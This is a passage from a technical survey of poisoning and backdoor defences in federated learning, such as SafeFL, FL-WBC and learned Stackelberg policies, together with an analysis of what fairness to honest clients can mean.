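| Rise in loss, summed over all later rounds | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A one-step test on ordinary data would easily detect the disturbance in the steep direction, which honest training would soon have removed anyway, but would barely detect the lasting one in the flat direction. Over a very long horizon, the two disturbances do about the same total harm, but the one in the flat direction takes about 70 rounds to do half of its harm.

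The flat disturbance therefore does little harm unless some other loss rises in that direction. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label green cars as birds, and the loss on pictures of green cars rises by 3 for every unit of $y$. That loss is 3 higher at once and still 2.7 higher after 20 rounds. A forecast is useful only if the server measures the right harm. Testing the model on green cars detects the damage immediately, and a longer forecast adds only that the damage will last. Ordinary loss rises by just 0.005 now and 0.004 later, so looking further ahead doesn't help a server that measures only that.

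### Testing one step ahead

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) proposed an early one-step test in *Zeno*. The server keeps a small sample of data and uses it to score each client's gradient $g$ by the fall in loss it would produce, minus a penalty on its size:

$$S(g) = f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma g) - \rho\,\|g\|^2$$

In this formula, $f_r$ is the loss on the server's sample, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ sets the penalty's strength. The server drops the gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. Zeno scores each gradient using the server's sample instead of comparing it with the other gradients, so it does not need an honest majority. In principle, one honest client is enough, provided the server drops at least as many gradients as there are faulty clients.

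To see what the score can and cannot detect, suppose the two-parameter model is at (1, 1), with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.01$, and the server's sample has the same loss as the honest clients.

| Gradient sent | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1, 0.01) | 0.375 | 0.010 | 0.365 |
| Reversed: (−1, −0.01) | −0.625 | 0.010 | −0.635 |
| Honest in $x$, poisoned in $y$: (1, −2) | 0.360 | 0.050 | 0.310 |

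The reversed gradient stands out clearly. The last client moves $y$ from 1 to 2, but its score is only 0.055 below the honest one, and most of that difference comes from the penalty. Honest clients' scores are likely to differ by that much too, especially if their data are heterogeneous.

Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, who designed the search attack, also proposed two defences in 2020 that match the definition of $D_i(1)$ exactly. For each client, the server aggregates the updates with and without that client and tests both resulting models on its own validation data. Loss-based rejection removes the clients whose inclusion raises the loss most, and error-based rejection does the same with the error rate. Both require the server to set the number of clients to remove. A third version removes every client that either test would remove. The loss is a finer measure, because with 100 validation images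 the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point. The researchers reported that these defences stopped their attack in some tests but not in others.

Leaving out one client at a time can also miss collusion. Suppose two attackers send nearly identical updates to a server that aggregates with Krum, and Krum selects one of them. If the server leaves out the attacker who sent it, Krum will probably select the other attacker's update, and the loss will hardly change. Each attacker then appears harmless, although together they determine the global model.

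### Building test data from past global models

Both defences need suitable data on the server. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, try to avoid this need with a defence called SafeFL, which builds its own test set from the history of the global model. On the CIFAR-10 images it works as follows:

1. For the first 25 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into clusters, aggregates only the largest cluster, and stores each resulting global model.
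2. The server then creates 100 artificial examples. It picks a stored model at random, trains it on these examples for 15 steps, and measures how far the result is from the model it stored 15 rounds later. It adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce that distance, and repeats this 5,000 times.
3. In every later round, the server computes the loss of each client's model on the artificial examples.

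The artificial examples only have to produce different losses for models from honest and malicious clients, so they need not resemble the clients' data. The lookahead is one step, because the test evaluates the model a client has just sent. It uses past rounds only to build the test data.

SafeFL comes in two versions. SafeFL-ML excludes every client whose loss is above the median, and SafeFL-CL clusters the losses and keeps the clients in the largest cluster. The published results for SafeFL-ML can't come from the rule as published. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, excluding half the clients removes at least 20 honest ones, so SafeFL-ML can classify at most 80% of clients correctly. Dou and colleagues report 89% or more on CIFAR-10 under every attack in the main comparison.

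The results for SafeFL-CL are more plausible, though the columns for the two types of error appear to be swapped. The reported overall accuracy fits the error rates only if the column for honest clients flagged as malicious gives the share of attackers missed, and vice versa. The table below switches the columns back and compares SafeFL-CL with the forecasting defence FLDetector on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious in every round.

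| Attack | FLDetector: caught | FLDetector: false exclusion | SafeFL-CL: caught | SafeFL-CL: false exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | – | 0% |
| Search attack | 98% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 85% | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Search attack and distributed backdoor | 67% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| Both backdoors | 66% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
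| Adaptive untargeted attack | 80% | 13% | 97% | 6% |

In the distributed backdoor, each malicious client plants only part of the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. FLDetector did well when all attackers used one simple method and much worse when they mixed two. Its false exclusion rate was 35% even without an attack, which would seriously harm honest clients. SafeFL-CL correctly classified every client under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, whose updates stay within the normal spread. Under the adaptive attack, the global model reached 80% accuracy with SafeFL-CL and 65% with FLDetector.

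These results depend heavily on the details of the method. With a different clustering algorithm for the losses, only 70% of SafeFL-CL's decisions were correct under the search attack, which a server could match by accepting every participant. With 10 artificial examples instead of 150, its accuracy fell from 98% to 72% when attackers combined the search attack with the distributed backdoor.

The training set-up also helped, because each client took a single gradient step per round, which kept every honest model close to the global one. In ordinary federated averaging, clients take many steps, so honest models drift further apart and their losses would probably vary more. SafeFL-CL still made between 92% and 99% of its decisions correctly when each client had only three of the ten classes.

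The method still relies on an honest majority, both for the clusters in the first 25 rounds and for the clusters of losses. If attackers control the early global models, the artificial examples will reproduce the attackers' influence. SafeFL-CL keeps the largest cluster, so it tests whether a client's loss is typical, not directly for harm, and can exclude a client whose loss is unusually low as well as one whose loss is high.

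### Why targeted damage lasts in real models

The two-parameter example assumes that attackers can find a flat direction. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *FL-WBC* (2021), found evidence that successful targeted attacks do move the model in such directions. They define an attack's effect $\delta_t$ as the global model that training would have produced without the attack, minus the actual one. This is the same comparison of two futures, applied to all the attackers together. If all clients have equal weight and the attackers are absent for a while, their estimate of the effect changes from round to round as

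$$\hat\delta_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\prod_i \left(I - \eta H_{t,i}^k\right)\right]\hat\delta_{t-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_{t,i}^k$ is the Hessian of client $k$'s loss at its local step $i$. The factors 0.5 and 0.995 in the example come from this formula, with one step and identical clients.

If every Hessian is zero along the direction of the damage, the damage does not shrink. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, the product of the Hessian and the attack's effect was nearly zero when attacks succeeded. More than 60% of the Hessian's entries were zero in most training steps, so many directions are flat.

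Heterogeneous data make damage last longer. Suppose the loss of one client in ten has a curvature of 1 in some direction, while the loss of the other nine is flat there. With a step size of 0.5, each round multiplies a disturbance in that direction by an average of 0.95, instead of the 0.5 it would be if all ten clients had that curvature, and 36% of the disturbance remains after 20 rounds. Sun and colleagues give a similar explanation for their harder results on heterogeneous data, which is that clients with few classes train only part of the parameters.

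In the FL-WBC defence, honest clients repair the global model during their own training, after the server has aggregated the updates. The server evaluates updates as before. At each local step, a client estimates the curvature for each parameter from how much that parameter's gradient has just changed. Where the change is small, the client adds random noise to the parameter.

Such noise would not help in the quadratic example, because it averages to zero and so doesn't push $y$ back towards its best value. In a neural network the curvature varies with the parameters, and Sun and colleagues intend the noise to move the model out of the flat region. Noise may also work more simply, by disrupting the precise combination of parameter values that a targeted error depends on.

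The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each round had a 10% chance of an attack, in which five of the ten participating clients were malicious and tried to make the model mislabel a single image. Recovery meant that the model's confidence in the false label fell below 50%.

- With FL-WBC, the model recovered within one round on identically distributed data and within five rounds on heterogeneous data, at a cost of less than 5% in ordinary accuracy.
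- With the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, it had not recovered after ten rounds.
- Noise on all parameters, at the same cost in accuracy, did not achieve recovery within five rounds on identically distributed data or ten on heterogeneous data.

The comparison with noise on all parameters is the most informative because it suggests that targeting the flat directions matters. The comparison with the median is less fair, since half the clients in each attacked round were malicious. Damage also faded faster when the attackers targeted ten images instead of one. Recovery then took five to eight rounds with the median and six to more than ten with the trimmed mean. Sun and colleagues explain that a change affecting more images needs more directions, so it is harder to confine to flat ones.

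A server can't compute this estimate exactly, because the Hessians depend on the clients' private data. It could try the approximate Hessians that FLDetector and SecureAFL use for their forecasts. But these come from a few recent changes in the global model, so they probably contain little information about directions in which the model has barely moved.

### Learning a defence in simulated training

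A server can also estimate an update's long-run effects by simulating federated training. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed this approach, and *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. Both treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the server, as leader, commits to a strategy and the attacker responds to it.

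The server learns a policy, a rule for choosing what to do given the current global model. In each round the policy sets three numbers, which control how the server aggregates updates and how it cleans the finished model of possible backdoors. The policy aims to maximise the discounted sum

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad r_t = -F(\hat w_t)$$

where $\hat w_t$ is the global model after cleaning and $F$ is its average loss on the clients' data. The server counts the loss in every round because clients may leave, and take the current model with them, at any time.

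Training the policy has two stages. Before federated learning starts, the server trains the policy on many simulated runs with different attacks. It uses a generative model and a small set of real images (100 for MNIST, 200 for CIFAR-10) to produce as much artificial client data as it needs. Attackers can also plan over future rounds, so the full version of the method trains the policy against simulated attackers that learn to respond to it. Once real training begins, the server adjusts the policy to the attack it faces. This adaptation lasted 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues report that neither stage was sufficient alone.

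The server never computes $D_i(H)$ for any individual client. It uses the long-run estimate to choose a defence's settings, and the defence then processes the updates as usual. This kind of lookahead can reduce total damage but does not identify which client caused it.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler version, trained only against fixed attacks, on moderately heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. The server selected ten of the 100 clients each round. Each cell below gives the accuracy on clean images, then the share of images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's label. The defence in the middle column combines FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed on the server's own data, and a cleaning step that limits the output of individual neurons.

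| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust with cleaning | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% / 10% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 10% |
| Search attack | 11% / 12% | 71% / 10% | 71% / 4% |
| Backdoor | 71% / 100% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 1% |
| Distributed backdoor | 70% / 78% | 66% / 99% | 67% / 28% |
| Search attack and distributed backdoor | 11% / 18% | 60% / 84% | 69% / 21% |

The combination that does no planning did almost as well as the learned policy against the search attack and the ordinary backdoor. The policy did much better against the distributed backdoor, both alone and combined with the search attack. But the server had trained the policy on these types of attack, and the policy could change its settings every round while the other defences kept theirs fixed. The results therefore don't show how much of the advantage comes from planning for later rounds. A version that adjusts the same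 three numbers but maximises only the next round's reward would be a better comparison.

As with the flat direction, a long horizon did not make up for measuring the wrong harm in tests with unfamiliar backdoors. The defence removed the backdoor almost completely when the server knew the trigger and the target label and trained the policy on the clients' real data. When the server did not know the trigger and used artificial ones instead, the backdoor still worked on nearly 50% of images at the end of training.

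### Objections and replies

The most common objection to these methods is that the server needs test data. If its sample contains no text in a minority language, an honest update that improves the model in that language may appear useless or harmful. Li and colleagues reply that public datasets on the server are widely accepted in federated learning, but the 100 to 200 images they use are a random sample from all the clients' data, which a real server might not be able to obtain. Dou and colleagues' method, SafeFL, avoids public datasets by generating artificial examples from early global models, but these examples may miss whatever those models had not yet learned.

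Dou and colleagues tested whether SafeFL makes the global model less fair between groups. On highly heterogeneous data without an attack, it introduced no more bias than plain averaging. But the test used CIFAR-10, which has no social groups, so they grouped images by whether the class label was odd or even. The result is therefore weak evidence about real minorities.

Generating better test data can also weaken privacy. In Li and colleagues' method, the server reconstructs approximate client data from the updates, as well as the likely trigger, to improve the policy during real training. This made the defence against unfamiliar backdoors more stable and reduced their effect by nearly 70%. The server blurs the reconstructed data, which Li and colleagues regard as sufficient protection, but secure aggregation is meant to prevent this kind of reconstruction. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that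 storing many global models may also expose client data.

The amount of computation depends on how far ahead the server looks. Testing 100 client models on 100 examples takes only 10,000 evaluations per round, and SafeFL's main extra requirement is up to 22.4 gigabytes of storage. Simulating the future separately for each client takes far more computation. Suppose ten clients take part in each round and each takes 300 local steps. To look 20 rounds ahead, the server has to simulate one future with all the updates and ten that each leave out one update. That takes 660,000 training steps for every real round, in which the clients themselves take 3,000.

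Training a policy in advance avoids this computation during real training. Li and colleagues point out that servers typically wait up to ten minutes for clients to respond, which leaves time to adjust the policy. They prove that the method finds an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve much by small changes, but the simulations beforehand can be lengthy. The number of iterations grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and the samples per iteration as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 64 times as many simulated samples. The proof also relies on a condition on the shape of the reward that has experimental support but, as they acknowledge, no theoretical justification.

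Errors also tend to grow the further ahead the server predicts. If it estimates the curvature in the flat direction as 0.05 instead of 0.01, it predicts that 0.975 of the disturbance remains after one round, when the true figure is 0.995. After 20 rounds, it predicts 0.60, when the true figure is 0.905.

Li and colleagues' bound for attacks that the server did not simulate has the same weakness. One of its terms is

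$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\,d_{\text{new}} - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m d_j\Big\|_{TV}$$

where $d_{\text{new}}$ describes how training unfolds under the new attack, $d_1,\dots,d_m$ describe it under the simulated ones, and the norm measures how much the probabilities differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is 1 for one round, 9.6 for ten rounds and 99 for 500. The difference between the probabilities can also only grow as training gets longer. A smaller $\gamma$ keeps the error down, but it does so by giving little weight to the distant rounds that lookahead was meant to cover.

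Finally, the effect of an update depends on what other clients send later. In the example with ten clients, the damage fades only if the server selects the one client whose data give that direction some curvature, so it stays if that client leaves. A server can average over many simulated selections of clients, but the simulation depends on a guess about how the clients' data differ. Li and colleagues trained the policy on a wide range of heterogeneity levels and numbers of attackers, and it reached higher accuracy than Krum and a clipped median in every case they tested on MNIST. All of those tests used the search attack, so they support the reply only for that attack.

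### Which threats need a longer horizon

A one-step loss test, with no simulation of later rounds, is enough against attacks that do visible damage at once, such as reversed or greatly enlarged updates. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, it was also enough against attackers that hide within the normal spread of updates. SafeguardSGD's windowed sums can catch these hidden attackers too, without test data or simulation, if the same clients return often.

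The choice of loss matters more than the length of the horizon, even for backdoors in flat directions, which seem to be the natural case for a longer horizon. A server can measure the damage in one step if it has the trigger, but otherwise a forecast of ordinary loss will miss the damage at any horizon. Knowing that damage will last is more useful for deciding whether to repair the model, as FL-WBC does, or return to an earlier version.

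The best experimental evidence for simulating many rounds comes from attackers that adapt to the defence, but it supports anticipating the attacker's response more than it supports a long horizon. The policy that Li and colleagues trained against adaptive attackers adjusted quickly to such an attack, while the simpler policy adjusted slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. Both policies maximise long-run reward, and they differ in the attackers they trained against.

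In theory, a multi-step estimate would be most useful against many small pushes from clients that rarely return. Suppose a different phone moves $y$ by 0.01 in each of 100 rounds. Each push raises the ordinary loss by less than 0.0001, and the server has no history for any of the phones, but together the pushes raise the loss on green cars by 2.4. A test on green cars would show a rise of only 0.03 per push, which random noise could easily hide. A longer forecast would give less weight to noise in steep directions, because that noise soon fades. But noise from honest phones in the flat direction would last as long as the attack, so the forecast could not remove it. None of these experiments tests such an attack or shows a harmful update that only a multi-step estimate can detect.

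## What fairness to a participant can mean

A defence that catches most attackers can still treat honest clients unfairly. Researchers use "fair" in at least five senses, and a server can satisfy one while violating another. Mao and colleagues, for example, wanted Romoa to protect "individual fairness", a phrase that means something else in most machine learning research. They considered it at risk when rules like Krum discard most clients' work.

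### Similar treatment for similar cases

The usual meaning comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who had in mind decisions such as which credit card a bank offers to a website visitor. Their principle is that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar outcomes. A decision rule $M$ gives each person $x$ a probability for every possible outcome, and it is fair if every pair of people satisfies

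$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

Here $d$ measures how different two people are for the task, and $D$ measures how different their outcome probabilities are. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the outcome probabilities can differ for a given difference between two people. Later work, such as *FairExpand* (2025), writes the right-hand side as $L\,d(x,y)$, where the constant $L$ scales that limit.

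In an aggregation rule, the clients take the place of the people, and the outcome is the weight the server gives each client. The smallest $L$ that works for all pairs of clients then measures individual fairness. A very large $L$ means that the server gives some similar clients very different weights.

The condition barely limits how differently a server can treat clients that are far apart. A server that compares updates can give an honest outlier almost no weight without violating the condition, as long as the weights fall gradually with distance. Dwork and colleagues also note that treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition. For a server, that means taking the unweighted mean of the updates, which a single attacker can move to any value.

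### Influence, accuracy, reward and groups

Participation fairness means honest clients keep their due influence on the global model. The influence ratio measures this by dividing a client's effective share of the aggregate by its nominal share. A client that holds 10% of the examples but gets 4% of the weight has a ratio of 0.4, and an excluded client has a ratio of 0.

The false exclusion rate measures the same problem for honest clients as a whole, but it may not show how exclusions are spread among them. With 20 honest clients, a rate of 5% could mean that each client is excluded from one round in 20, or that one client is excluded from every round. Telling these cases apart requires each client's influence ratio, averaged over many rounds.

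Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, describe a different test of participation fairness, based on which clients the server selects for training. A hospital would pass that test even if the server selected it every round and then excluded it from every aggregate. They also object to weighting clients by dataset size, because large clients can outweigh small ones. An influence ratio of 1 preserves that imbalance, so it is fair only if the nominal shares are fair.

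Performance fairness means that the global model works about equally well for each client. One measure is the accuracy of the worst-served client, and another is the standard deviation of accuracy across clients. The standard deviation is not enough alone, because it is zero even when the model is equally inaccurate for every client.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) builds this aim into training with the q-fair objective:

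$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Here $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss and $p_k$ is its nominal share. With $q=0$, this is ordinary federated training. The objective weights client $k$'s gradient by $p_k F_k^q$, so with $q=1$, doubling a client's loss doubles its gradient's weight. As $q$ grows, the objective approaches minimising the highest client loss, which is also the aim of agnostic federated learning, the framework behind Romoa-AFL.

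Suppose ten clients of equal size train a one-parameter model. The best value of the parameter is 0 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth, and each client's loss is the squared distance between the parameter and that client's best value.

| $q$ | Final parameter | Loss, each of the nine | Loss, tenth client | Average loss | Influence ratio, tenth client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
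| 1 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 4.5 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.0 |

Equal losses require the tenth client to have five times its nominal influence, while each of the other nine falls to 0.56 times its own. Performance fairness can therefore conflict with participation fairness. It can also help an attacker, because a malicious client that pretends its best value is 1 gets the same extra influence. Mao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that fair training methods may amplify poisoning because poisoned data are rare too.

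Fairness can also mean rewarding clients in proportion to their contribution, which Taik and colleagues call collaborative fairness. It matters most when the clients are competing companies, and the reward may be money or a better model. The ratio of reward to contribution should be the same for every client. Researchers often estimate contribution with the Shapley value, which is the average gain from adding a client, taken over all the orders in which the clients could join.

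The result depends heavily on the test data. Suppose hospitals A and B both have data on common illnesses, and either hospital's data are enough for the model to diagnose all of them. Only hospital C has data on a rare illness.

| Measure of contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, 2% of test cases rare | 49 | 49 | 2 |
| Shapley value, 50% of test cases rare | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Accuracy lost if the hospital leaves, 2% rare | 0 | 0 | 2 |

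C therefore deserves 2% of the reward, half of it or all of it, depending on the measure.

Group fairness concerns the gap in a model's performance between demographic groups, such as women and men or older and younger patients. The gap can be in accuracy, for instance, or in the share of sick patients that the model detects. Members of a group are often spread across clients. Most hospitals treat patients of all ages, so a server that receives only each hospital's average accuracy can't calculate the gap between age groups.

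Fairness between groups doesn't guarantee fairness to individuals. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a company that makes offers to the right number of people from a minority but deliberately picks the wrong ones. Fairness to individuals doesn't guarantee fairness between groups either. They prove that the Lipschitz condition guarantees equal average outcomes for two groups only when the groups are similar as a whole under $d$. If phones in one language community send systematically different updates, a server that compares updates can satisfy the condition and still exclude that community more often.

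### Which kind of fairness Romoa protects

In 2021, Mao and colleagues set out to protect honest clients' influence on the global model. This is participation fairness, but the two papers they cite for "individual fairness" both concern Dwork and colleagues' notion, not how much influence a participant has on training. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) built tools to try to prove that a classifier never treats two close inputs very differently. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) searched for the measure of similarity under which a given model would be fair.

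The 2021 experiments reported only the global model's accuracy, its errors and the success of attacks, so they did not measure fairness in any of the five senses. An influence ratio would have been easy to add, because Romoa's server already computes weights for every client.

In 2024, Mao and colleagues mixed several notions of fairness. They again objected to discarding clients' work, but also wrote that individual fairness requires that "different individuals be treated similarly", which omits the condition that the individuals be similar. They described federated learning as more concerned with collaborative fairness, but measured performance fairness, using the standard deviation of test loss across honest clients. They say this metric also considers the model's usefulness, but the formula includes only the standard deviation.

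Romoa-AFL is claimed to have a fairness guarantee that the original Romoa lacks. The guarantee concerns the model's loss under the worst mixture of the clients' data, so it is about performance. Romoa-AFL could meet it and still give an honest client very little influence.

### Three cases that separate the notions

Suppose a server excludes an honest hospital in every round because its patients are unusual. Of these patients, 90% have illnesses that other hospitals also see, and the model diagnoses 97% of them correctly. The other 10% have a rare illness, and the model diagnoses 60% of them correctly. The model's overall accuracy there is 93%, so the hospital may look well served even though its influence ratio is 0. That figure doesn't show the gap of 37 percentage points between the two groups. If the consortium rewards only updates that enter the aggregate, the hospital also gets no reward.

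The tenth client in the earlier table is in the opposite position. With ordinary training it keeps its full weight, but its loss is 81 times that of any other client because the other nine clients' updates move the model towards a different solution. Reporting only influence ratios and false exclusions would miss this problem.

In the third case, an honest client and a careful attacker send nearly identical updates. Participation fairness protects the honest client's influence but doesn't entitle the attacker to any. If $d$ compares updates, the Lipschitz condition requires the server to treat the two clients almost equally. The server can satisfy both only with information that the updates don't contain.

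### Why a hard threshold violates the Lipschitz condition

Many defences give a client full weight if its score is on one side of a threshold and none if it is on the other. Suppose a server accepts every one-parameter update within 0.5 of a reference value of 0.4. It accepts an update of 0.89 and excludes one of 0.91. The updates differ by 0.02 and the weights by 1, so the condition

$$|\omega(x)-\omega(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$$

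requires $L$ to be at least 1/0.02 = 50, where $\omega$ is the client's weight before the server normalises the weights. For updates of 0.8999 and 0.9001, $L$ must be at least 5,000. Since two updates can lie on opposite sides of the threshold and be as close as one likes, no finite $L$ works.

In a fixed group of clients, some finite $L$ always exists, because the closest pair across the threshold is a nonzero distance apart. But the server can't know in advance how close the next pair will be. The same argument applies to Krum, and to any other rule that gives each update either full or zero weight, unless the rule gives all possible updates the same weight.

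A continuous weight can satisfy the condition. Centred clipping, described earlier, multiplies a client's pull by $\min(1, \tau/r)$, where $r$ is the client's distance from the reference point. This factor changes fastest just beyond $r=\tau$, at a rate of $1/\tau$. Two clients' distances from the reference point differ by at most the distance between their updates, so the condition holds with $L = 1/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the update of 0.89 gets a factor of 1 and the update of 0.91 gets 0.98.

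Randomising a hard threshold can also satisfy Dwork and colleagues' condition, because the condition applies to probabilities. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that any decision rule satisfies it if the decision-maker adds suitable random noise to the input. In the example, the server could add noise with a density proportional to $e^{-4|t|}$ to each client's distance before applying the threshold. It would then accept the update at 0.89 with a probability of 52% and the one at 0.91 with a probability of 48%, and the rule would satisfy the condition with $L=2$. A typical honest client at a distance of 0.1 would be rejected in about one round in fifty. These rejections average out for a hospital that takes part in every round, but a phone that takes part once gets either full influence or none.

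### Leniency towards attackers

The same condition protects an attacker that resembles an honest client. If the honest client has weight $\omega_h$ and the attacker's update is a distance $\varepsilon$ from the honest client's, the attacker's weight must be at least $\omega_h - L\varepsilon$. With $L=2$, a distance of 0.02 and full weight for the honest client, the attacker's weight is at least 0.96.

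How much harm this does depends on what the attacker adds. In the earlier ten-client example, eight clients' updates average 0.10 and the other two average −0.20. If one of those two is honest and the other malicious, a server able to exclude the attacker alone would get an average of 0.067.

| Treatment of the two similar clients | Average update |
|---|---|
| Keep both | 0.04 |
| Exclude both | 0.10 |
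| Give both half weight | 0.067 |

Halving both weights gives the ideal result because the attacker has only duplicated the honest client's update, exaggerating a real minority's influence. But the server would have to know that exactly one of the two clients was malicious, and the honest client's own influence ratio would still be only 0.56. If the attacker's update differs slightly from the honest one, the extra harm in one round is small, but such differences can accumulate over many rounds.

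### Whether updates, data or conduct should be similar

These results depend on measuring similarity between updates, which the server can see. But an attacker chooses its own update and can easily make it resemble an honest client's. Honest updates also vary with the random batches, so a client's weight could change from one round to the next even if its data stays the same.

Similarity between datasets seems more relevant to training, since two hospitals with similar patients should have similar influence. But the server can't see the data, and someone would still have to decide which differences matter. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ in most respects but may have a similar risk of stroke. Likewise, two hospitals with different scanners may be similar for one task and different for another.

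Two clients are similar in conduct if both trained honestly on real data, whatever the data were. If $d$ is zero between any two honest clients, the Lipschitz condition requires the server to give them equal influence ratios, and participation fairness follows. Romoa's phrase "individual fairness" would be defensible on this reading, but Mao and colleagues did not propose it, and Romoa's scores compare parameters. Conduct is the hardest of the three for a server to observe. Romoa's monitoring of local steps comes closest to doing so, but a client can fake its uploads.

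Choosing $d$ is unavoidable, because every rule is fair under some version of it. Yeom and Fredrikson prove this by defining the distance between two inputs as the difference in how the rule treats them. For the threshold in the example, this distance is 0 between any two accepted updates and 1 between an accepted update and an excluded one. The server's operator would then have to argue that 0.89 and 0.91 are as different as 0.4 and −40.8. Yeom and Fredrikson aim to make such assumptions visible so that people can debate them.

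Dwork and colleagues wanted the similarity measure to be public, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They distrusted the company making the decisions, whereas a federated learning defence guards against the clients it scores. Publishing the exact score would help attackers, as tests of the forecasting defence FLANDERS showed. A consortium could still publish which differences between clients should matter, and let an outside auditor check the secret score against those criteria.

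### Whom the measures leave out

Even a carefully chosen fairness measure may protect the wrong party. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning, published up to December 2024, and found that many do not specify whom their definition of fairness protects. When the client is a hospital, its patients are the ones who suffer from a bad model. A small spread in accuracy between hospitals does not show whether the model works equally well for different patients within each one.

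Taik and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the field they discussed. Papers on performance fairness cite healthcare more often than any other field, but most test on standard image sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a minority class stands in for a disadvantaged group. Mao and colleagues' experiments and Dou and colleagues' bias test have the same weakness.

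Taik and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at work on collaborative fairness, the subject of 26 of the papers. Some collaborative fairness schemes give a worse model to clients that contribute little, which may punish a hospital for having unusual patients or little money. Taik and colleagues accept that rewarding contribution can be reasonable between companies of equal power. But they argue that stopping free-riders, clients that take the model without contributing, is a security matter, and that calling it fairness hides the harm to honest clients. Their evidence shows what researchers define and measure, but not how often clients suffer this harm in practice.

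They raise a similar question about defences against poisoning, which is whether excluding a legitimate client costs more than missing an attacker. If $p$ is the probability that a suspicious client is malicious, excluding it reduces the expected cost when

$$p\,C_a > (1-p)\,C_e$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of keeping an attacker and $C_e$ the cost of excluding an honest client. If $C_a$ is ten times $C_e$, the server should exclude any client that is more than 9% likely to be malicious. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. Much of $C_e$ falls on the excluded client and the people it serves, through lost rewards, a damaged reputation or a model that works badly for them. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too low.

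## Excluding participants: who is dropped and what is lost

A server may exclude honest clients because its defence is badly tuned. But arguably no amount of tuning can solve the problem while the server judges clients only by the updates they send. An attacker can send exactly the same update as an honest outlier, by copying that client or by training on invented data, and such a server must then accept both or reject both.

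### The same update, honest or malicious

Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, illustrate this with six clients that train a small model to compute the logical OR of two inputs. Half of each client's data is the input (0, 0), labelled 0. The other half is (0, 1) for five clients and (1, 0) for the sixth, labelled 1 in both cases.

If the task were instead to return the second input, the five clients' data would still be correct, but the sixth client's answer for (1, 0) would be wrong, and the server should reject its update. The updates are the same in both cases, so a rule that keeps the sixth client when it is right also keeps it when it is poisoning the model.

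Rance and Svoboda trained the OR version with no attackers, but the server still removed one client per round as a precaution. With either Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy on the sixth client's data fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy for the other five clients stayed at 100%.

The argument still holds if the server keeps a record of past rounds, because an attacker can imitate an honest outlier in every round, as the ten-client example showed. Side information would invalidate it, because the argument assumes that the server has only the updates. In the OR example, one trusted answer for (1, 0) would be enough. In the case of a hospital, an auditor could confirm that its scans were real. The side information has to cover the unusual case, so a thousand trusted examples of (0, 1) would not help.

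A server can also give a suspicious client partial weight, but this leaves some error whether the client is honest or malicious. Suppose the best parameter value is 0 for the data of eight clients and 1 for the data of two others. If all ten are honest, the best overall value is 0.2. If the two are malicious, it is 0. The server receives the same updates either way, so whatever value it chooses is at least 0.1 off in one of the two cases.

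Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this reasoning into a proof of the permanent error described earlier. They also designed the mimic attack to exploit it. All malicious clients copy one honest client's updates, so a server can't filter out the copies without losing the original.

### How heterogeneous data lower the limit

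The earlier bound assumes that the spread of honest gradients never exceeds a fixed value $G^2$. This fails even in simple problems. If one client's gradient is $\theta$ and another's is always 0, their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the spread grow with the average honest gradient:

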